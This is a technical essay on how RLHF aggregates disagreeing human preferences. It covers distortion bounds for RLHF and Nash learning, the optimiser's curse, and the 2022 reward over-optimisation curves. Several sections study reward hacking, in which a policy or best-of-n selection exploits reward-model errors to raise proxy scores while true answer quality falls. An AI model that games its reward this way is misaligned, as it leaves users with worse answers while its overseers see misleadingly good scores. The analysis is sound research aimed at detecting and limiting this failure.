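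Asking for ratings instead of comparisons avoids this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression on people's satisfaction recovers the population mean. But the developer would have only the ratings people report, and the mean rating is a good guide to mean satisfaction only if one person's 8 out of 10 means roughly the same as another's.

The impossibility proof also assumes that people always choose the answer they prefer. Inconsistent choices can show how much people care. Someone who barely prefers one answer will often pick the other, while someone with a strong preference rarely will. In the small repeat test described earlier, people repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones.

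If people choose this way, a minority with strong feelings makes its choices more reliably than a nearly indifferent majority, and the pooled win rate reflects some of the difference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model. A person with satisfaction $u$ picks $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))\big)$$

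where satisfaction runs from 0 to 1. The number $\beta$ measures how sharp people's choices are. It has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty, which usually goes by the same letter. At $\beta = 0$ every choice is a coin flip. At $\beta = 4.6$ a person picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, and at $\beta = 10$ about once in 22,000 times.

On this scale, the grant information in the college-aid example is worth 1 to the 20% who need it and 0 to the rest. The alternative is worth 0 to those who need the grants and 0.1 to everyone else. The grant information has the higher mean, 0.20 compared with 0.08.

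| Sharpness of choices | How often the grant information wins |
|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 52.6% |
| $\beta = 4.6$ | 50.8% |
| $\beta = 10$ | 41.5% |
| Perfectly consistent | 20% |

Up to a sharpness of about 5, the grant information wins more often than it loses, and the fitted score ranks it first. Above that, the wealthier students express their mild preference so consistently that the ranking flips. Label noise can therefore help with the wrong target, even though it makes the noisy target worse. Relying on this would be unwise, because the benefit disappears if people make random mistakes as often when they care a great deal as when they care little.

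Asking people the same question repeatedly measures intensity more directly. If one person compares the same two answers many times, how often they choose each one shows the gap in their satisfaction between the two. The developer can then average these gaps across people. This works only if everyone has the same $\beta$, since otherwise a careful annotator with a weak preference would look like a careless one with a strong preference. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeats per person and task would be enough to recover the ranking by average satisfaction.

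### How much satisfaction can be lost?

Knowing that the score can pick the wrong answer doesn't tell us how bad the wrong answer will be. Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with a ratio called distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{highest average satisfaction that any allowed policy achieves}}{\text{average satisfaction under the method's policy}}$$

Distortion is the ratio of the best achievable satisfaction to the satisfaction the method achieves, in the worst case over every possible population, as the number of comparisons goes to infinity. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy. A distortion of 2 means it loses half the achievable satisfaction in the worst case. When the developer limits the KL divergence, the comparison is with the best policy under the same limit.

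Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no score and looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The table gives approximate results for large $\beta$.

| | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between $\beta$ and $\beta^2/4$ | at least exponential in $\beta$ |
| Nash learning | $\beta/2$ | $\beta/2$ |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least $\beta/2$ | at least $\beta/2$ |

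In their model, direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF. For $\beta = 4.6$, an illustrative value not estimated from data, their exact formulas give a distortion of 2.34 for Nash learning and between 3.1 and 5.5 for RLHF without a KL limit.

No method can do better than 2.34 at this sharpness if each person makes only one comparison. To see why, suppose 2.3% of people get a satisfaction of 1 from a special answer and 0 from many ordinary ones, while everyone else gets 0.01 from each ordinary answer and 0 from the special one. The first group cares 100 times as much, but its members can't choose their favourite more than 100% of the time, so their choices depart from a coin flip only 43 times as far as everyone else's. With these group sizes, the two groups' preferences cancel and every comparison splits 50–50. The data therefore can't distinguish the special answer,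 whose mean satisfaction is 0.0229, from the ordinary ones, whose mean is 0.0098.

The example also shows a weakness of distortion as a measure. The best answer is 2.34 times as good as the others, but only 0.013 better on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratios become large most easily when all the answers are nearly worthless to the average person.

The upper bounds come from enclosing the S-shaped choice curve between two straight lines, which make it possible to go from average win rates to average satisfaction. At $\beta = 4.6$, one line is 2.34 times as steep as the other. Nash learning's policy does well in a direct comparison with the best policy, so the proof uses the lines only once, which contributes a factor of 2.34. RLHF's preferred answer is known only to do well against a random opponent, so the proof has to relate both it and the best answer to that opponent. Each of these steps contributes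 a factor of 2.34, which gives 2.34² ≈ 5.5.

### Why a KL limit can make things worse

The exponential bound for RLHF comes from an example with three answers, in which the policy can hardly ever produce the answer that is compared most often. At $\beta = 10$, the satisfaction levels are as follows.

| | One person in 2,200 | Everyone else | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.0005 |
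| C | 0 | 1 | 0.9995 |

C is by far the best answer, and A is much better than B, with people choosing A over B 73% of the time. But if C is so common in the data that nearly all comparisons involving A or B are against C, both lose almost every time, so their scores depend on rare wins.

B wins about 5.0 comparisons in 10,000 against C, nearly all of them from the tiny minority who love B. A wins about 3.5 in 10,000 against C. Some of these wins come from the same minority, who are indifferent between A and C and pick A half the time, and the rest come from the majority occasionally choosing A by mistake. If C is more than about 3,100 times as common as A or B, these rare wins outweigh the direct comparisons between A and B, and B gets a higher score than A.

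This mistake does no harm if the policy is free to choose C, which has the highest score. But suppose the policy starts by giving A and B about half the time each, and C with an extremely small probability. A KL limit of about 0.7 lets the policy move entirely to A or entirely to B, but doesn't let it produce C often enough to matter. RLHF moves the policy to B because B scores higher than A. Average satisfaction is then about 0.0005, whereas moving to A would have given 0.1, so the distortion is about 220.

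The loss grows exponentially because A's mean falls in proportion to $1/\beta$ as choices get sharper, while the minority needed to put B ahead shrinks roughly like $e^{-\beta}$. At the lower sharpness of 4.6, a minority of 3.5% puts B ahead in the same kind of example, and the distortion is about 6.

Such a gap between the comparison data and the policy's own answers seems unlikely in an ordinary training run. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the failure depends on this gap. It analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme scores. If the compared answers come from the same distribution as the starting policy's answers, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, which is within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee.

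When the two distributions differ, Oko and colleagues measure the mismatch by $B$, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities under them. If no answer is more than 100 times as common in one as in the other, $B$ can be 4.6. In a representative case, distortion then grows roughly in proportion to $\beta B$. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the resulting loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of answers that the current policy produces.

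RLHF's distortion also depends on how the developer pairs answers. Gölz and colleagues prove that it has no upper limit if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models with a Bradley–Terry fit and shows users some models more often than others.

### What Nash learning changes

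Nash learning treats training as a game between two policies. Each produces an answer, a random person picks the better one, and each policy's payoff is its probability of winning minus its probability of losing. The method looks for an equilibrium, where neither policy could do better by changing. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that the equilibrium policy has a win rate of one half against any other policy that gives a single answer. If the population prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no single answer can achieve this, so the equilibrium policy mixes all three.

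In the first three-answer example, A beats both B and C, so Nash learning selects A, which also has the highest mean. Adding copies of C doesn't change this, because A beats every copy. In the example with the KL limit, the only realistic opponents are policies that mix A and B, and A wins 73% of those comparisons, so Nash learning again moves to A. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's guarantee holds for any population, starting policy, KL limit or way of sampling pairs.

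Nash learning still can't recover how strongly people feel when the comparisons don't record it. If the college students choose consistently, leaving out the grant information wins 80% of the time, and the equilibrium policy without a KL limit is never to mention it. RLHF without a KL penalty reaches the same policy. Nash learning avoids forcing win rates into a single score, but a majority with mild preferences can still outvote a minority with a great deal at stake.

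The distortion figures so far are for the worst possible population, so they are a poor guide to the loss in a typical one. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, provide a rare measurement based on human ratings, though people rated four coffees, not chatbot answers. They simulated one comparison per person for training and calculated satisfaction from held-out ratings. For each group of people, they compared the learned policy with the best fixed choice for that group. Nash learning's distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28, meaning the best fixed choice would have given that group 28% more satisfaction. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced the figure to 1.08.

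## Why does strong optimisation pick out responses the score gets wrong?

With unlimited comparisons, the score's only fault would be that it has the wrong target, but limited data also makes it noisy. Even if its errors average zero across all answers, an answer can rank at the top because it is good or because an error happened to raise its score, and a longer search finds more answers of both kinds.

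### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) covers this problem for people who rank options by estimated value. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a manager who picks that project expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) gives a gap of about 2 for 30 projects.

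A disappointed manager hasn't necessarily chosen badly. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the curse is in the over-optimistic estimate, not the decision. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that when the options' true values are one unit apart, the winning estimate is still 0.54 too high on average, but the manager picks the best option 73% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

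The manager can also choose the wrong project when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose two projects are both worth 0, but one estimate has an error of 1 and the other has an error of 0.25. Each project has the higher estimate half the time. On average, the noisy project's estimate is 0.77 too high when it wins, while the other's is only 0.05 too high when it wins. The manager loses nothing by choosing either project, because both are worth the same. But if the noisy one were worth slightly less, a manager who trusted the raw estimates would still choose it nearly half the time. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value the manager expected beforehand, and a Bayesian calculation moves noisy estimates furthest.

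### How far off is a panel's average?

When a developer averages direct ratings, the amount of disagreement determines how large the errors are. Suppose $A$ annotators, drawn at random from the population that counts, each rate the same answer $N$ times. Write annotator $i$'s $j$-th rating as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the population mean. The term $a_i$ is the gap between that person's stable opinion and the mean, and its variance across people, $\tau^2$, measures systematic disagreement. The term $e_{ij}$ is an error on one occasion, and its variance, $\omega^2$, measures label noise.

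The panel's average is $\mu$ plus the average of $A$ personal gaps plus the average of $AN$ slips. Averaging independent quantities divides their variance by how many there are, so the variance of the panel's error is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{A} + \frac{\omega^2}{AN}$$

Raising $N$ shrinks only the part that comes from slips. For example, with $\tau = 1.5$ and $\omega = 1$:

| Panel | Ratings collected | Typical error |
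|---|---|---|
| 4 people, once each | 4 | 0.90 |
| 4 people, 25 times each | 100 | 0.76 |
| 100 people, once each | 100 | 0.18 |

The two larger panels use the same number of ratings, but repeatedly asking the same four people mostly gives a precise measure of those four people's opinions. Systematic disagreement can therefore make the score a noisy target as well as a wrong one, because the score depends on who happened to be on the panel. The formula also relies on random recruitment, since hiring more annotators of the same kind doesn't remove a bias they share.

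When each annotator rates an answer once, the formula reduces to the rule from *DARC*: the spread of the ratings divided by $\sqrt{A}$.

### Four raters and a pool of answers

Suppose four in five of a policy's answers are uncontested, with a true mean rating of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across ratings. The rest are contested, with a slightly lower true mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 2. Four people rate each answer once, so the average rating has a standard error of 0.25 for an uncontested answer and 1 for a contested one. The developer samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest average rating. The results below assume normally distributed errors.

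| n | Average score of the winner | Chance that the winner is contested | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.06 | 20% | −0.060 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 16% | −0.049 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 23% | −0.069 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 54% | −0.162 |
| 64 | 1.36 | 91% | −0.274 |
| 256 | 1.95 | over 99.9% | −0.300 |

With two candidates, picking the higher-scoring one helps a little, because contested answers are worse on average and beat uncontested ones only 39% of the time. With many candidates, the winner needs a score well above 0, which uncontested answers almost never get. About one contested answer in ten scores above 1, compared with one uncontested answer in 32,000. The winner is therefore almost always contested, and its true quality falls towards −0.3 as its score keeps rising.

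Disagreement makes a score less reliable, but optimising that score lowers quality only if the contested answers are worse on average than the others. If their true mean were also 0, quality would stay flat. If it were +0.3, the same search would raise quality towards 0.3.

Hiring 64 raters instead of four cuts both errors to a quarter of their size. The highest-scoring of 64 responses is then contested 40% of the time, and its average true quality is −0.12. This is much better than the −0.27 with four raters but still worse than a random pick, and searching over enough responses would again bring it down to −0.3.

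Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version of this result. If scoring errors are normally distributed and their spread depends on an answer's true quality, the quality of the answer best-of-n picks tends, as n grows, towards whichever level has the noisiest scores. This happens because the log-probability of an error large enough to reach a score $s$ is roughly $-s^2/2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. True quality changes this only in proportion to $s$, so the noise matters more at extreme scores. In their simulations, making the worst answers the noisiest could push best-of-n below random selection. In one of the failing cases, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

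A trained reward model differs from this picture because it doesn't keep a separate average for every answer. It learns from other prompts and answers, which smooths out many individual errors but makes the remaining errors correlated across similar answers. If it overrates a confident tone, it overrates thousands of confident answers. Sampling a thousand answers then gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of an overestimate. But a policy can learn to exploit a shared error, which it can't do with a random error on a single answer. The table is an idealisation, so its values of n are not predictions.

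### The 2022 scaling curves

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of over-optimisation in reward models. Fitting precise curves would have taken a great many human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. For every pair of answers, they labelled the one this "gold" model scored higher as the better answer. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

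Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Each method has its own fitted constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score, relative to the start | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ |
| Value of $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
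| Height of the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Value of $d$ where the gain is all lost | twice the peak's | 2.7 times the peak's |

The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very near the start, where its slope would be infinite, and the paper acknowledges this.

The decline is gradual because best-of-n's KL divergence grows slowly with n. If quality peaked at n = 100, where the KL divergence is 3.6, the formula predicts that quality would return to its starting level only at four times that divergence, which takes about five million samples. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score accurately.

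Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score fell less under optimisation. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score reached at a given divergence, although, according to the paper, this result may depend on the training settings.

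Luck plays a large part in the results for individual prompts, which the average curves don't show. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge. The best of 100 was a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

The labels came from a single, consistent gold model, so they contained neither label noise nor systematic disagreement. Nor was the reward model trained towards the wrong target, since unlimited comparisons would recover the gold model's ranking. The curves measure how far a finite network trained on finite data departs from the gold model when a policy is optimised against that network. Like the earlier ROUGE result, they show over-optimisation without any disagreement, so they can't show how much disagreement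 adds. Experiments with deliberately noisy labels address that question more directly.

### Why equal noise can't cause a decline

One might explain the falling gold score by saying that the policy had found the proxy's random errors. Gao and colleagues show why this isn't enough. Suppose true quality $X$ is normally distributed, and the proxy score adds independent normal noise $Z$ of the same size for every answer. Then the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

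$$\mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and noise have equal variances, each extra point of score adds, on average, only half a point of quality. This shortfall is called the optimiser's curse. Noisier scores make the gain in quality smaller, but it stays positive, so choosing a higher-scoring response still helps.

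Gui and colleagues prove that the same holds for any bounded quality if the noise is independent of quality and the logarithm of its density never curves upward. Normal noise meets the density condition, and so does Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides. Under such noise, a higher score is never evidence of lower quality. The worked example falls outside the theorem only because its contested answers are both worse and noisier than the rest, so the noise depends on quality.

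Something else must therefore explain the 2022 decline, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then write answers far longer than anyone wants. On this account, the errors are systematic and occur in the kinds of answers that optimisation moves the policy towards.

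### When errors are heavy-tailed

Optimisation can fail even when the reward model's errors are independent of true quality, if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is very large, not because both are fairly large. So if the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, an extremely high score is mostly due to a very large error.

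*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty protects against this. It proves that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an average score as high as you like while its KL divergence from the starting policy is as close to zero as you like.

Suppose an answer scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Changing the policy so that scores above 1,000 occur 1% of the time instead of once in a billion answers, while keeping the relative probabilities of all other answers the same, raises the average score by about 15 with a KL divergence of only 0.15. Making scores above a million occur once in 100,000 answers gives the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003. The same gain needs less divergence at higher scores because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more likely the rare answers have become, while the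 gain grows with their scores. If scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, making scores above 1,000 occur 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000.

Kwa and colleagues also show that a policy with almost no KL divergence from the untuned model can hardly change the average of a light-tailed quantity. If true quality is light-tailed, these policies get huge proxy scores with answers that are barely better than the untuned model's. A KL penalty doesn't rule them out, because the penalty on them is close to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem proves only that such policies exist, and they accept that whether training finds one depends on how training unfolds.

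When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the news is much better. As the developer weakens the penalty, average quality grows without limit, provided quality itself has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues give an example to show that independence matters. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and errors occur only for answers within one standard deviation of the average, where they have a variance of 4. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from middling answers with lucky errors. (The paper gives 0 as the limit of expected quality when one keeps only ever-higher scores. It should be 1, because a high score still favours the best of the middling answers. Either way, quality stops improving.)

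Gui and colleagues find three outcomes for best-of-n when errors are independent of quality. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, worth 1, and half are wrong, worth 0. With normal errors, the share of right answers among those selected approaches 100% as n grows. With Laplace errors of scale 1, it levels off at 73%. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to 50%, so any early gain from selection is later lost.

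The effect of heavy tails can appear only at large n. In simulations up to n = 512, the team drew errors from Student's t, a family of distributions whose tails get lighter as the degrees of freedom increase. With 6 degrees of freedom or fewer, quality began to fall in every case. With 30, it was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, and found scores consistent with light tails in 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 strings written by a chat model. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. The best one they found was so unlikely that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are fairly reassuring about two older models, but the tests measured the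 scores and not their errors, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

If errors typically have light tails, heavy tails don't explain the 2022 curves either. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on an answer's quality, so answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes also tend to be bad.

### Does disagreement produce heavy tails?

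On a bounded rating scale, this failure can't occur in the strict sense. If everyone rates from 0 to 10, no average can be more than 10 points from the truth, and the standard deviation of an answer's ratings can't exceed 5. The average of four ratings then has a typical error of at most 2.5. These limits rule out the extreme errors in the construction above.

Bradley–Terry scores have no such ceiling, but split votes keep the fitted gaps small. Very large gaps therefore come from comparisons where people agree, or from a network extrapolating beyond the comparisons in its training data.

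Unequal disagreement makes large errors more common than they would be under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. In the four-rater example, errors across the whole pool have a standard deviation of 0.5. Errors more than three times that size occur 2.7% of the time, ten times as often as under the normal distribution, and nearly always on contested answers. The tails are still light by the mathematical definition, because the chance of a large error eventually falls as fast as it would under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

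A technically light tail gives limited reassurance at realistic values of n. Kwa and colleagues point out that a model with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores are always bounded. They treat a score as effectively heavy-tailed if it behaves that way over the range it covers. The score in the four-rater example failed without heavy tails. Disagreement seems more likely to cause trouble through uneven noise across kinds of answer than through unbounded errors.

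### How many samples are too many?

Best-of-n is the easiest method to analyse, because its effect depends only on how answers rank. Let $u$ be the fraction of the policy's answers that score below a given answer, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at that point in the ranking. The expected quality of the winner is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The weight $n u^{n-1}$ is the density of the best rank among n draws. At n = 64, 47% of the weight falls on the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues stress that a defect confined to that top 1% could ruin a deployment while hardly affecting the reward model's overall accuracy. A defect confined to the top 0.1% would likewise have almost no visible effect until n approaches 1,000.

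Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize's value. In their abstract they call a rise followed by a fall inevitable, but their theorem allows four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise then a fall, and a fall then a rise.

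The theorem also includes the claim that any bounded measure of quality changes direction at most once as n grows, which is too strong. If $Q(u)$ were $1 + \sin(\ln(-\ln u))$, then $V(n)$ would be a sine wave in $\ln n$, changing direction every time n grew about 23-fold. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker result that $V$ can't change direction more times than $Q$. If quality rises with the score and then falls near the top, $V$ has at most one peak, and a developer can find it by increasing n until quality stops improving. This requires measuring true quality, for example with a trusted judge's ratings of a sample.

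To test how small a defect can matter, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the proxy identical to the true reward except among the top 5% of scores, where they reversed the relationship. From about n = 50, a softened best-of-n that sometimes picks lower-scoring answers earned about 10% more true reward than always picking the highest-scoring one.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put a limit on the damage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's answers, and let $R$ be the highest possible reward. Up to a constant factor, and once n is large enough, best-of-n falls short of a chosen ideal policy by at most

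$$\frac{R\,C \log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $C$ measures coverage and is larger when the starting policy rarely produces the answers that the ideal policy favours. Drawing more samples makes a good answer more likely to be among the candidates, which shrinks the left-hand part of the bound. But it also increases exposure to the reward model's errors, because best-of-n can produce any given answer up to n times as often as the starting policy does. The average squared error can therefore grow by up to a factor of n, and its square root by $\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring the logarithm, the n that balances these effects grows as $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, so a reward model with one-eighth of the error justifies about four times as many samples.

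A small example shows how the $\sqrt{n}$ in the bound can be realistic. Suppose 99 answers in 100 are worth 0.5 and are scored correctly. The other one is worthless, but the reward model scores it just above 0.5. The root-mean-square error is only 0.05, and a random answer is worth 0.495 on average. But the highest-scoring of 100 random answers is worthless 63% of the time, so the selected answer is worth only 0.18 on average. Huang and colleagues prove that for each n there are cases about as bad as the bound allows. They also propose a more pessimistic selection rule whose guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows.

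Even a high correlation between the score and true quality does not guarantee that strong optimisation will improve the answers. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume a known correlation on the starting policy's answers and calculate the smallest improvement consistent with it. Applied to best-of-n with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9, their formula guarantees an improvement of about 0.7 standard deviations of true quality at n = 16, but none by n = 64. This is the worst case, in which the score's errors fall on exactly the answers that best-of-n selects.

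In experiments, the decline can happen but is far from universal. Huang and colleagues used best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with an open reward model as judge. As n increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the predicted reward kept climbing. Gui and colleagues looked for the same problem in public data covering 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six involved a Python programming test. With one reward model, correctness peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, selection made the answers worse from the start, by 8 to 17 points at n = 32.

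The other four tasks showed no such defect, so most of the reward models could safely be used to pick the best of 32 responses. A larger pool might still include rarer responses that the models rank wrongly. All the tasks had answers that a program or answer key could check, so the study didn't measure how often the top of the ranking is wrong on prompts where people want different things.

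## Who loses when the average is maximised correctly?

Suppose the developer fixes both earlier problems, so that the score ranks answers by the population mean and has no errors to exploit. Five people rate answer A at 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and all five rate answer B at 7. A has the higher mean, 7.4 to 7. If the policy starts by giving each answer half the time, tuning it until it always gives A raises average satisfaction from 7.2 to 7.4. Four people's satisfaction rises from 8 to 9, while the fifth person's falls from 4 to 1.

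### Other ways to score the same ratings

The minimum is the rating of the least satisfied person. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average among a chosen fraction of the worst off, here a fifth. Zou and colleagues use a third measure, the entropic value:

$$V_\beta = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-\beta R)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a randomly chosen person's rating, and $\beta$, which is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty, sets how heavily low ratings count. The entropic value is close to the mean when $\beta$ is close to 0 and approaches the minimum as $\beta$ grows. The last column shows a version of A that 999 people in 1,000 rate at 9 and one rates at 1.

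| | A | B | A, with one unhappy person in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.4 | 7 | 8.99 |
| Minimum | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Average of the worst fifth | 1 | 7 | 8.96 |
| Entropic value, $\beta = 0.05$ | 7.1 | 7 | 8.99 |
| Entropic value, $\beta = 1$ | 2.6 | 7 | 7.6 |

With five people, A wins on the mean, while B wins on the minimum and the worst fifth. The entropic value switches from A to B at a $\beta$ of about 0.07. With one unhappy person in 1,000, B wins only on the minimum, because the minimum does not depend on how many people are unhappy.

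Zou and colleagues show that the entropic value is also a kind of worst case. It is the lowest total an opponent can reach by changing how much each person counts, where the total is the reweighted mean plus a penalty equal to the KL divergence from equal weights divided by $\beta$. Against A at $\beta = 1$, the opponent does best by giving the unhappy person 99.9% of the weight. The reweighted mean is then 1.0 and the penalty is 1.6, for a total of 2.6.

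Label noise easily distorts all of these measures except the mean. Suppose everyone's true satisfaction with B is 7, but each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of five ratings then averages 5.8, and the lowest of 100 averages 4.5. Hiring more raters therefore tends to lower B's minimum rating, even though nobody is less satisfied. A single rating of 1 could also be a mistake.

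### Is an unhappy minority a malfunction?

A developer who aimed to maximise average satisfaction and succeeded can reasonably deny that anything went wrong. The classic argument for this aim is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites to justify adding up users' utilities in RLHF. Suppose each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. Suppose society's preferences satisfy them too and treat everyone symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities, which in a fixed population gives the same ranking as the mean. Less formally, someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people would expect a rating of 7.4 from A and 7 from B.

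One can accept the theorem but question the ratings. Harsanyi's utilities represent people's preferences between gambles, whereas *The Sign Estimator* acknowledges that its utilities cover only definite outcomes. Someone might rate three answers 9, 7 and 1, yet prefer a certain 7 to an 80% chance of the 9 and a 20% chance of the 1. For that person, the fall from 7 to 1 is worse than the ratings suggest, and if everyone felt that way, the sum of their Harsanyi utilities would be higher for B.

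The entropic value can be used to calculate how large this effect has to be for B to overtake A. It ranks answers in the same order as the average of $-\exp(-\beta R)$, which gives a lost point more weight the lower the rating already is. At $\beta = 1$, a fall from 2 to 1 counts as about 1,100 times as bad as a fall from 9 to 8, which is implausible for most chatbot answers. But B overtakes A at $\beta = 0.07$, where the lower fall is only 1.6 times as bad. A strict utilitarian could therefore choose B on a fairly modest assumption about what the ratings mean.

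Others reject the sum and give priority to the worst off, a position associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Taken literally, this means choosing an answer that everyone rates at 2 instead of answer A. *GTAlign* (2025) describes a family of rules that range from the average to the minimum, depending on one parameter, though it balances the user against the language model rather than one user against another.

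*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) proposes a different standard called uplift, under which every type of person must do better with the system than they would alone. If the unhappy person would have managed a 3 without help, A fails this test no matter how much the other four gain. Uplift compares each person only with themselves, so one person's 7 doesn't have to mean the same as another's. It allows any amount of inequality once everyone has gained something.

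A developer may also be able to avoid choosing between the mean and the minority by giving different people different answers. Brodkey and colleagues describe two equally common types of user and two answers, each worth 1 to a different type and 0 to the other. Any policy that treats everyone alike averages 0.5, but one that chooses answers based on each user's type can average 1.

In their coffee study, two methods that learned a single policy for everyone raised average satisfaction above what people got from a randomly chosen coffee, but lowered it for several subgroups. The worst-served group did better with a random coffee, where its distortion was 1.12, than under Nash learning, where it was 1.28. The team chose some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average, so a randomly chosen group would probably lose less. Random choice is not a general remedy, however. It had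 the worst result, 1.74, in a parallel test where a language model playing different people rated answers to "Why is the sky blue?", partly because two of the six answers were false.

### People, prompts and objectives

A developer who reports a better "tail" may mean that the least satisfied people are happier with a given answer, that a system does better on its worst prompts, or that an answer scores higher on its weakest objective, such as safety. Improving one doesn't necessarily improve the others.

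Suppose a system answers five prompts, and the ratings for every answer are 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1. The average is 7.4 on every prompt, so no prompt stands out as bad. If the same person gives the 1 each time, the system serves that person badly on every prompt. If a different person gives it each time, everyone averages 7.4 across the five prompts, which is better than the 7 they would get from answers like B. You can't distinguish these cases by looking at one answer at a time. A rule that always protected the least satisfied rater would leave everyone worse off in the second case.

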